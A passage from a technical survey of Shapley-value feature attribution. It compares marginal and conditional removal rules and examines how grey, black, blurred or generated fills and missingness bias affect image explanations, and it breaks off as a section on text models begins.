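If the features are independent, knowing some of them says nothing about the rest, and the two rules agree. They differ most when one feature is an exact copy of another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the simplest such case. The model is f = x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are 0 or 1 with probability one half, and x₂ always equals x₁. For the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

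| | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | ½ | ½ |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | ½ | 1 |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | ½ | ¼ |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0 | ¼ |

The two rules differ only in v({2}). The marginal rule keeps x₂ = 1 and draws x₁ at random, which gives ½. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output is 1 and half the credit goes to x₂, which the model does not use.

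The conditional rule moves less credit between features when their correlation is weaker. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulate a linear model, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, for normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the input (1, 1, 1). The marginal rule gives (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional rule gives x₂ 2 + ρ/2 and x₃ 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, both values approach 2.5, which obscures the difference between the two coefficients.

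### Should an unused feature get credit?

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a real-world feature, such as a person's income, from the number entered in the model's income field. Only the number causes the output. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a chosen value and leaves the other inputs alone, as in an experiment. Judea Pearl writes the expected output as E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks a value that is set rather than observed. Setting some inputs does not change the distribution of the others, so the result is the marginal rule. In the copied-feature example, observing x₂ = 1 tells us that x₁ = 1, but entering 1 in the x₂ field does not change x₁.

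The argument doesn't depend on what causes what in the world. The marginal rule is the same whether income causes savings or savings cause income, because the model's inputs cause its output either way.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule but approximated them with the marginal rule because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is the right definition, and they wrote partly to stop others from replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional rule.

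They also ran experiments with linear models, taking the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one, they repeatedly picked four of 561 smartphone motion measurements at random and trained a model to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, the marginal values were much closer to the correct ones than the conditional values. But for a linear model, the marginal rule gives this same formula, so the experiments measure how far apart the two rules are. Someone who prefers the conditional rule has no reason to accept the formula as the standard.

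Sundararajan and Najmi reach the same conclusion from the dummy property, which they apply to f instead of v. The conditional rule violates this property by giving nonzero attributions to the seven features that their diabetes model does not use. If a company stops its model from using sex to comply with the law, a conditional explanation may still give sex a large share, just as lifting ability got credit in the moving company's hiring model.

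The conditional rule can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples is the model f = 100x + y, with three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A higher y always raises the output, yet y's attribution is about +16.1 for (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1). In these data y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected output by far more than the one point that y can add. A reader who compared the two explanations would think that a higher y lowers the output.

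People who favour the conditional rule think it is useful to give credit to unused features. A lender might remove race from its model but still use postcodes that reveal it. If race is among the features being explained, the conditional rule can give it credit, whereas the marginal rule always gives it zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the effect in a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on survey data from 25,535 people. The model did not include body mass index (BMI), but the conditional rule gave BMI credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. The researchers add that an analyst can also find such proxies by checking the correlations directly.

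### Combinations that never occur

The main argument against the marginal rule is that it can create impossible rows by combining values from different rows. In an example from US census data in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), the rule may keep "never married" from the person being explained and draw "husband" from someone else. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model with a third feature that is always the product of the first two. If the first two are kept at 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but the marginal rule draws it independently of them, so almost every model run for that coalition uses an impossible row.

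These are off-distribution inputs, unlike any the model was trained on. The model still returns a number for them, but its training did not ensure that the number is sensible. Changing a model's outputs only on such inputs can alter its marginal attributions, even if all its predictions on real data stay the same.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, point out that when features depend on each other, many different formulas give identical predictions on all real data. In the copied-feature example, x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ are three such formulas. For the input (1, 1), the marginal rule gives (½, 0), (0, ½) and (1½, −1), while the conditional rule gives (¼, ¼) every time. Chance may determine which formula a training algorithm finds, so a marginal explanation can depend on details that never affect a prediction. A defender of the marginal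 rule can reply that these details would matter if the columns stopped matching after deployment, for example because a sensor failed. The three models would then give different predictions, and only the marginal explanations would have shown beforehand that the models use the columns differently.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence may produce very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. For such a model, Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal values correct by definition. The two groups would agree on what each rule outputs, so their disagreement is about what an explanation should measure. Aas and colleagues extend KernelSHAP to dependent features and suggest combining the Shapley values of features that depend on each other. This would remove the disagreement in the copied-feature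 case, since the pair gets ½ in total under both rules.

The dispute continues in *InstaSHAP*, where Enouen and Liu (2025) use the conditional rule because they think the baseline and marginal rules overemphasise a model's algebra and neglect the statistics of the data. They also identify a drawback of the conditional rule. Under it, two features can have a joint effect either because the model combines them or because they carry the same information, and Shapley values divide both kinds of effect equally without showing which is which. For example, the model f = x₁ doesn't combine features, but under the conditional rule x₁ and its copy have a joint effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½.

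### Experiments by Frye and colleagues

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested the two rules on real and synthetic data. In some tests they averaged each feature's Shapley values over the whole data set, and this average can be read as the part of the model's accuracy that the feature accounts for.

Their first experiment used census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the sex column. The second version had the same test accuracy and made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. Zero is a fair description of how the second network responds when only the sex column changes, but it would mislead an auditor checking whether the network still treated men and women differently,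 since nearly all of its decisions were unchanged.

In the second experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. The rest were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give the five highest attributions to those five features. The marginal rule failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule failed far less often at every noise level.

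The marginal rule failed because it created outliers. Half of the replacement rows have the opposite hidden value, so mixing one of them with normal features produces a point that the detector flags. This is good evidence that the marginal rule can give wrong answers, because the correct answers come from how the data were built, not from either rule's formula. But a model built to detect unusual combinations is an especially hard test for a rule that creates them, so the result can't be used to estimate the rule's error rate on ordinary models.

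In a third experiment, a network classified abalone, a type of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. Its inputs included four weights and three lengths, all closely correlated. One feature had a large negative average under the marginal rule, which would mean it made the model less accurate. The averages were positive under the conditional rule.

Frye and colleagues also show that as a model's predictions approach the true outcome probabilities, the conditional v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given only the features in S. The explanation then shows which features are informative, whatever formula the model uses. They checked this on a drug-use survey, using ten yes/no answers to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with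 the conditional values for a single forest trained on all ten features. TreeSHAP, which some authors class as conditional, gave values closer to the marginal ones.

The table gives the mean squared error when v(S) is used to predict the model's output on the complete input. It compares the marginal rule with two estimates of the conditional rule. One uses a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for the absent features, and the other uses a surrogate.

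| Data | Marginal rule | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

On the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436, and the surrogate's error was very close to it. The table is useful for comparing estimates of the conditional rule, but it cannot show that the conditional rule is better than the marginal one, because the conditional average is by definition the prediction with the smallest squared error.

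### Estimating the conditional rule

The marginal rule needs only a sample of rows, while the conditional rule requires the distribution of the absent features given each possible set of present ones. Kumar and colleagues count 2^d such distributions for d features.

Filtering the data for exact matches soon fails. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall, since the data may contain nobody else of exactly that height. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if all of a person's values are unique, matching on any feature leaves only that person's row, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over the possible orders then gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would be enough to give BMI and sex identical attributions.

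One remedy is to accept near matches, such as people within 0.025 feet of the right height. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on the diabetes data and got different attributions, with no clear way to choose between them. Another remedy is to assume the data follow a convenient distribution, such as a multivariate normal. This is fast but can be badly wrong if the assumption fails. Generative models are more flexible, but it is hard to check whether they have learned so many distributions correctly.

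Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, estimate that sampling from a conditional distribution takes 10 to 100 model runs per coalition, compared with one for a fixed baseline. They also prove that a surrogate that fits its training data perfectly gives the same values as exact matching, including equal shares for unique rows. An analyst who chooses the conditional rule gets one of several estimates of it, which may disagree.

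### Is either rule a measure of importance?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither the marginal rule nor the conditional rule measures importance in general. They call the choice a "catch-22" because the marginal rule depends on what the model does with inputs it was never trained to handle, while the conditional rule depends on an extra model of the data and on which features the analyst includes.

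They illustrate the last problem by adding a redundant feature. Suppose a model multiplies two independent yes/no features, A and B, each equal to 1 half the time, and both are 1 in the input. (The numbers are invented.) The average output is ¼ with neither present, ½ with one present and 1 with both, so A and B each get 0.375. Now include a third feature, C, that is an exact copy of B. Under the conditional rule, A is added after B's value is known in two thirds of the orders instead of half, and A raises the average output more in those orders. Its share rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model and its predictions have not changed, but A now looks more important than B and C combined. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking proxy, two audits of the same model could report different figures for B, depending on whether they included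 C.

One response, from Frye, Rowat and Feige, is to keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, only the orders ABC, BAC and BCA are allowed. C then gets nothing and B gets the full 0.333, but A keeps its 0.417, so including C still changes the result. The restriction gives up the symmetry property, because two features with the same information no longer get the same share. In the census data, marital status and family relationship had equal conditional values, because each largely determines the other. When age, sex, native country and race had to come first, sex went from a small value to the largest, accounting for about 3% of the model's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues object that such results depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

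Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two rules isn't a flaw, because each suits a different purpose. They recommend the marginal rule, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and the conditional rule, which is "true to the data", for using a model to learn about the world.

Their example of the first purpose is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by exactly the feature's marginal attribution.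 The experiment still shows how much an applicant could lose by following the conditional ranking, which would have them change features that the model barely uses.

For the second purpose, they used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional rule ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top, because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory would want to include those genes.

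The marginal rule can also serve this purpose with a different model. When Chen, Janizek and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, the credit was spread over those features too. They also say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

Chen and colleagues add in their survey that correlated features cause the same trouble outside Shapley values. If two columns of a linear regression are nearly identical, many pairs of coefficients predict equally well, so the fitted pair is somewhat arbitrary. This rebuts the claim that Shapley values are uniquely defective, but it doesn't address Kumar and colleagues' example, in which one model has two different explanations because the analyst listed an extra column.

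### Compromises between the two rules

Two later proposals try to keep the marginal rule's focus on the model without relying on impossible inputs. Yeh and colleagues start from a fixed baseline b and multiply each output by p, the probability density of the hybrid row:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Yeh and colleagues call this the joint baseline. A row that could never occur has a density of zero, so the model's output on it has no effect. The method requires an estimate of the density, but still only one model run per coalition. Yeh and colleagues prove that it is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms about both the model and the data.

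The drawback is that the attributions explain f × p, the model multiplied by the data density, instead of f. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example where this fails badly. Two independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product. The version that averages over many baselines therefore always gives x₁ zero attribution, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

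Taufiq and colleagues' own proposal, ManifoldShap, also restricts the model to realistic inputs but leaves its outputs as they are. In its simplest form, it draws replacements as the marginal rule does, throws away every hybrid that falls outside a chosen region Z, and averages the outputs on the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \;\big|\; (x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr]$$

In practice, Z is an estimate of where real data lie, and a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic rows can provide it. Model behaviour outside Z does not affect the attributions. Within Z, replacements keep their relative frequencies from the marginal rule, so Taufiq and colleagues find the method less sensitive to correlations than the conditional rule.

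ManifoldShap does not guarantee that an unused feature gets an attribution of zero. In the copied-feature example, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If x₂ = 1 is present, the method discards every draw with x₁ = 0, and the resulting attributions are (¼, ¼), the same as under the conditional rule.

The choice of Z can determine the attributions when the features are less closely linked. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ in 90% of rows instead of all of them, both values remain equally common, and the model is still f = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the marginal rule gives (0.5, 0) and the conditional rule gives (0.3, 0.2). If Z includes the mismatched rows, ManifoldShap gives the same attributions as the marginal rule. If Z excludes them as too rare, it gives (0.25, 0.25), which is further from the marginal rule than the conditional rule is. The user therefore has to decide how rare a combination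 must be to be excluded from Z.

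## Removing image regions with grey, black, blurred or generated pixels

Shapley explanations of images usually treat regions as the features, because single pixels make poor ones. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them, and changing one rarely affects the classifier's output. The removal rule fills each absent region with a flat colour, pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph, or new content generated by a second model.

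### From a photograph to v(S)

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) divides the process of explaining an image classifier's output into five steps. First, an algorithm segments the image into regions, such as square patches from a grid or superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, places a chosen number of centres on the image, assigns each pixel to the centre closest to it in colour and position, recalculates the centres and repeats until they settle. Second, the explainer draws a coalition S, the set of regions to keep. Third, it fills the absent regions. Fourth, it runs the classifier on the resulting image and records the output for the class being explained as v(S). Fifth, after many coalitions, it converts the outputs into attributions.

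With 49 regions there are about 563 trillion coalitions, so image explanations nearly always rely on a sample.

The choice of segmentation can matter more than the formula used to compute the attributions. Pihlgren and Främling found that replacing a 7 × 7 grid with 49 SLIC superpixels raised SHAP's average on one faithfulness score from 14.6 to 17.5. On the grid, scores for the formulas of SHAP, LIME and two other methods differed by at most 1.2. They used the same fill throughout, so these results don't measure how much the fill matters.

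### Four meanings of "mean colour"

A colour photograph stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and "filling with the mean" can refer to several averages of these values. For example, on a scale from 0 to 255, half of a photograph might be uniformly blue sky, (100, 160, 220). The other half might be a bird with equal areas of black, (0, 0, 0), and near-white, (240, 240, 240).

| Name | What it averages | Result |
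|---|---|---|
| Data set's mean colour | All pixels of all training images | (120, 115, 105), a brownish grey |
| Image's mean colour | All pixels of this photograph | (110, 140, 170), a greyish blue |
| Channel mean | One channel, such as red, over either set of pixels | 110 for red in this photograph |
| Superpixel's own mean | Only the pixels of the absent region | (120, 120, 120) for the bird, (100, 160, 220) for the sky |

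A mean colour consists of the means of the three channels, but the term is ambiguous about which pixels are averaged. Code that averages the channels together instead of separately would give this photograph the value 140 in all three, which is a grey with no blue tint.

Pihlgren and Främling use two different mean colours. They fill absent regions with the mean colour of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but in their faithfulness test they cover pixels with the mean colour of the image itself. Their preprocessing subtracts the ImageNet mean from every pixel, so that colour becomes zero. Setting a pixel to zero therefore makes it grey if done after this step, but black if done before it.

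### Why a plain region can get zero

LIME uses the superpixel's own mean by default, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*. Let $x_u$ be the original value of pixel u in superpixel k, and let $\bar x_k$ be the average over that superpixel. If $z_k$ is 1 when the superpixel is present and 0 when it is absent, the classifier receives

$$\tilde x_u = z_k\,x_u + (1 - z_k)\,\bar x_k$$

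In a uniformly coloured superpixel, every $x_u$ equals $\bar x_k$, so changing $z_k$ does not change the image the classifier receives. All its marginal contributions are therefore zero, and so is its Shapley value. In the example above, the blue sky gets zero even if the classifier recognises birds only by the sky behind them.

A fixed baseline gives zero attribution to any feature that already equals its baseline value, and this problem is harder to avoid with images. A black fill gives zero to black regions. Filling each region with its own mean colour gives zero to plain regions of any colour, and superpixel algorithms are designed to produce regions of nearly uniform colour.

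Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape lies across four bright superpixels. If removed superpixels are filled with black, the detector outputs 1 only when all four are present, so each gets a Shapley value of ¼. If each is filled with its own mean colour instead, the flat patches are still bright enough that the detector always outputs 1, and all four get zero. With this fill, their formulas for LIME also give a bright superpixel inside the shape the same coefficient as one that doesn't touch it.

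Smaller superpixels make the problem worse. When all regions are absent, filling each with its own mean colour produces a mosaic of flat patches, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the photograph and on this mosaic. With finer segmentation, the mosaic looks more like the photograph, so there is a smaller difference to divide among the regions. If each region is a single pixel, the fill leaves the image unchanged and the difference is zero.

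Filling a region with its own mean colour also breaks Covert, Lundberg and Lee's rule that the result should not depend on the withheld values, because the mean reveals information about the hidden region. Blurring and filling with the whole image's mean colour break the rule too, although the image's mean reveals much less. Black, a fixed grey and the data set's mean colour all follow the rule.

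### Fills in current software and research

SHAP's image masker has no default fill, so users must supply replacement values or choose either a blur of a given width or one of two inpainting algorithms, "inpaint_telea" and "inpaint_ns". These algorithms extend the surrounding colours into the hole without using a trained model. The masker can also divide the image into a hierarchy of rectangles. An official SHAP example uses "inpaint_telea" and allows 500 runs of the classifier.

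Someone who copies that example will therefore use different regions and a different fill from someone who runs LIME with its defaults. The two fills can also miss a region's effect in different coalitions. Inpainting a small hole in the middle of a plain wall restores the wall, so the region has almost no effect while its neighbours are present. If the neighbours are absent too, the algorithm has to work from more distant colours, and the same region may matter. Filling the region with its own mean colour restores the wall in every coalition.

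*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) changes the regions but keeps a simple fill. Its features are connected light or dark shapes, which may be nested, so an explanation can attribute a prediction to a large elongated structure or a small circle. It fills absent shapes with a constant mid-grey rather than a mean. Pixels outside all the shapes keep their original values, so the attributions explain the difference in prediction between the full image and the same image with every shape greyed out. Where an absent shape overlaps a present one, the shared pixels stay visible.

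The effect of replacing a region with mid-grey depends on the kind of image. Prabhakaran and colleagues test their method on everyday photographs, satellite images, tissue samples, birds and galaxies. In a galaxy image with a black sky, a grey shape may be brighter than most of its surroundings. The paper's insertion and deletion tests use the same grey as its explanations, so the good scores cannot show whether grey is a neutral choice.

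### What each fill leaves in the picture

A model can treat a flat fill colour as evidence for a class. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered the main object in ImageNet photographs with black. A ResNet-50 then often classified a covered prairie grouse as a black grouse, and it classified covered bee-eaters, which are colourful birds, as kites or vultures. The fill can also resemble the object it replaces, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey.

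The outline of the fill is also informative. A black fill that exactly follows the edge of a pair of sunglasses leaves a silhouette of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners. The broken mask covers the same area in the same colour but has no recognisable outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy was lower with the intact mask than with the broken one, but the difference was much smaller with black or grey fills than with a method designed to ignore the covered area. The comparison is imperfect because the broken mask leaves part of the object visible, but the difference between methods suggests that the network was using the outline.

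Removing the sunglasses may therefore hardly reduce v(S), because their silhouette remains. The sunglasses then get too low a Shapley value, and a reader may conclude that the classifier relies on the face around them.

Sharp borders cause problems even when their shape carries no information. The early layers of a convolutional network contain filters that respond to edges, and a flat patch adds edges that weren't in the photograph. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw unusually strong activations along the border of a covered square, and suggest that the sudden change in pixel values triggers these filters. Pihlgren and Främling use a soft mask that fades from the fill colour to the photograph near the border of each region. This avoids the hard edge, but it leaves some of the absent region visible and changes some pixels in neighbouring regions.

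Blurring avoids hard edges and unusual colours by leaving much of the image's information in place. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) heavily blurred ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. An attribution based on blurring therefore measures the effect of fine detail. A classifier that recognises oranges by their colour and round shape might give nearly the same output for a blurred orange, so the orange would get little credit.

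### What each baseline assumes

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, argue that every baseline involves an assumption about what a missing pixel is. They study integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a whole baseline image into the photograph and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each total by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Because the classifier receives blends of two images rather than photographs with regions removed, their results don't carry over directly to Shapley values for regions, but their arguments about what each baseline means mostly still apply.

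A black baseline represents missing pixels as black, so the black parts of a killer whale get no importance. For images, the maximum distance baseline moves every pixel as far as possible from its original value. Dark pixels become bright and bright ones become dark, producing something like a high-contrast negative. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such an image contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence.

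A blurred baseline gives more importance to pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring hardly changes the others. Random noise avoids this bias, but independently drawn pixels lack the similarity between neighbours found in real photographs. Noise centred on the original pixel values also preserves some of the original. The last option is to average over real training images, the image version of the marginal rule. Filling regions this way would give them natural texture, but the result would be a collage, and the pasted region might contain another recognisable object.

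Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best baseline. They tested baselines by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording the drop in the model's output. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines, and so did blurred images when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

### Missingness bias

The pixels that replace a removed region can change a model's prediction even when the region is irrelevant. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by these replacement pixels rather than by the lost information. Jain and colleagues measured it by removing 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped them for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer can work without the dropped patches because it converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's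 position, and its later layers can process any number of tokens. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels, so removed pixels must be replaced.

On complete photographs, the predictions were spread fairly evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With half the patches blacked out at random, the ResNet mostly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread.

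In one example, both networks correctly classified a complete photograph of a flatworm. With 75 of the 196 patches removed at random, the ResNet predicted "crossword", and with the 75 least salient patches removed, it predicted "jigsaw puzzle". The transformer predicted "flatworm" both times. With the most salient patches removed, the transformer predicted "sea slug", which is wrong but reasonable, while the ResNet predicted "cliff dwelling".

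Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones. Filling the removed regions with the data set's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring and very large patches reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and removing superpixels also caused it.

The comparison between the two networks changes both the architecture and the removal rule, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. It was still much less biased than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further, so only part of the transformer's advantage comes from dropping tokens. Black fills can still mislead vision transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a transformer that correctly detects a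 brain tumour in a complete scan but predicts "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts, although the tumour is still visible.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared black and grey fills with layer masking, their own method for convolutional networks. Layer masking needs no retraining. It passes a mask of the absent region through the network, so that each layer works only on what is present. At the region's border, it fills a narrow strip with averages of nearby visible values to avoid creating an edge. The table shows results for a ResNet-50. Each figure is the area under the curve of a metric plotted against the share of regions removed, and higher is better. Class entropy measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

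| Removal rule | Accuracy, random patches | Accuracy, most salient patches first | Accuracy, random superpixels (SLIC) | Class entropy, random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.347 | 2.57 |
| ImageNet mean colour | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.418 | 3.29 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.542 | 5.65 |

The mean colour was slightly better than black in every column. With both fills, removing random patches hurt accuracy more than removing the most salient ones first, although the opposite should happen if accuracy depends only on the information that is left. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most salient patches tend to be next to each other, while scattered squares look like a maze or crossword. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first hurts accuracy more, as expected. This is strong evidence that the pattern of holes, as well as the missing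 content, causes the errors.

### Measuring the bias

Sridhar and colleagues define missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class frequencies:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{c} p'_c \,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and $p'_c$ is the share when each feature is absent with a fixed probability. The bias is zero if the two shares are equal for every class. In an invented example, a model classifies 50% of complete scans as "tumour", but only 20% of the same scans with black patches. The bias is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19.

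Jain and colleagues instead used class entropy, the share of unchanged predictions, and a measure of how closely related the old and new classes are. When predictions on complete images are spread evenly over K classes, the KL divergence equals ln K minus the entropy, so the two measures are almost equivalent on ImageNet. The KL divergence also works when some classes are more common than others.

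The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If half the scans classified as "tumour" switched to "healthy" and an equal number switched the other way, the class frequencies would stay the same and the bias would be zero.

The measure can also indicate bias when there is none. Suppose the model classifies 60% of complete scans as healthy. With every region absent, the best guess for each scan is "healthy", so the share rises to 100% and the measured bias is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, which is more than in the first example. This happens because the measure counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities. Under an exact conditional rule, the average probability of "healthy" would not change. The measure is most useful for comparing fills at the same rate of removal, or when most of the relevant information is still visible.

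### How the bias enters the attributions

An invented example shows how the shift affects Shapley values. A scan has two regions, the tumour and the surrounding tissue, and the classifier uses only the tumour. It gives a tumour probability of 0.9 for the complete scan and 0.1 whenever the tumour is absent. With a neutral fill, removing the surrounding tissue would leave the output at 0.9, so the tumour would get a Shapley value of 0.8 and the tissue 0. If blacking out the tissue instead lowers the output to 0.3, the tumour gets 0.5 and the tissue 0.3. The classifier then appears to rely on the surrounding tissue, and a reader can't tell from the attributions alone that the fill is responsible.

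Jain and colleagues tested the effect on LIME explanations. They explained each photograph with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed hardly more than random rankings would. The transformer's explanations were identical by construction, because its tokens were dropped and no fill colour was involved, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

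They also removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. On the ResNet, the network's own explanation did no better than a random ranking. But the test also blacked out patches, so the bias may have spoiled both the test and the explanations. On the transformer, the network's own explanation clearly did best.

These experiments used LIME, but there is reason to expect Shapley values to be affected at least as much. LIME removes each region with probability one half, so most of its altered images keep about half of the photograph, and it gives more weight to those that keep more. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. With 196 patches, about three quarters of the weight therefore falls on marginal contributions to coalitions in which more than a quarter of the image is absent. The ResNet's predictions were mostly unrelated to the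 photograph by the time a quarter was absent. Unless one more black square makes the image look more like a crossword, the bias may partly cancel, because each marginal contribution compares two images with nearly the same number of missing patches.

Training a network on images with missing patches reduces the bias. Ordinary training also reduces it when data augmentation covers parts of the images with grey, as some common methods do. Whether grey is neutral therefore depends on how the network was trained.

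### Generated pixels

Another way to avoid strange images is to have a generative model fill the removed regions with plausible pixels that fit the present ones. The classifier then runs on the completed image. Sridhar and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) as examples of this approach. Averaging the classifier's output over many completions would estimate the conditional rule, while a single completion gives only one draw from it.

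The completed image may look natural, but the generator can put back what the explainer removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout has been removed. The middle of a dog's face most likely contains a snout, so the generator may draw a new one. The classifier's output then barely changes, even if it depends entirely on snouts.

Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if it detects a snout and 0 otherwise, and that we divide a photograph of a dog into two regions, the snout and the rest of the dog. If we fill absent regions with neutral grey, the output is 1 when the snout is present and 0 when it is absent, so the snout has a Shapley value of 1 and the rest has 0. If we instead use a generator that can complete the dog from either region, the output is 1 unless both regions are absent, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

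The conditional rule gives the same result for a feature and its exact copy, and it raises the same dispute about giving credit to features that the model doesn't use. A fill that draws snouts is therefore unsuitable for testing whether a classifier relies on them.

The attributions also depend on what the generator has learned. For the same classifier and photograph, a generator trained mainly on dogs would restore the snout, while one trained on landscapes might draw grass in its place, which would give the snout most of the credit. The generator has the most influence in small coalitions, where it fills in most of the picture, and these count as much in the Shapley formula as large ones. Training a good generator is also expensive, and its errors can look as realistic as correct completions, which makes them harder to notice than a grey square.

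## Removing words with mask tokens, mean embeddings, substitutes or deletion

A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then adds numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*). An explainer can remove a word before the lookup, by changing the tokens, or after it, by changing the embedding. It can also delete the word, because text models accept inputs of different lengths, unlike a model that expects ten table columns.

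### One sentence under each rule

Suppose a classifier scores film reviews for positive sentiment, and the word "not" is absent from "The film was not bad".

| Rule | In place of "not" | Length | Resulting sentence |
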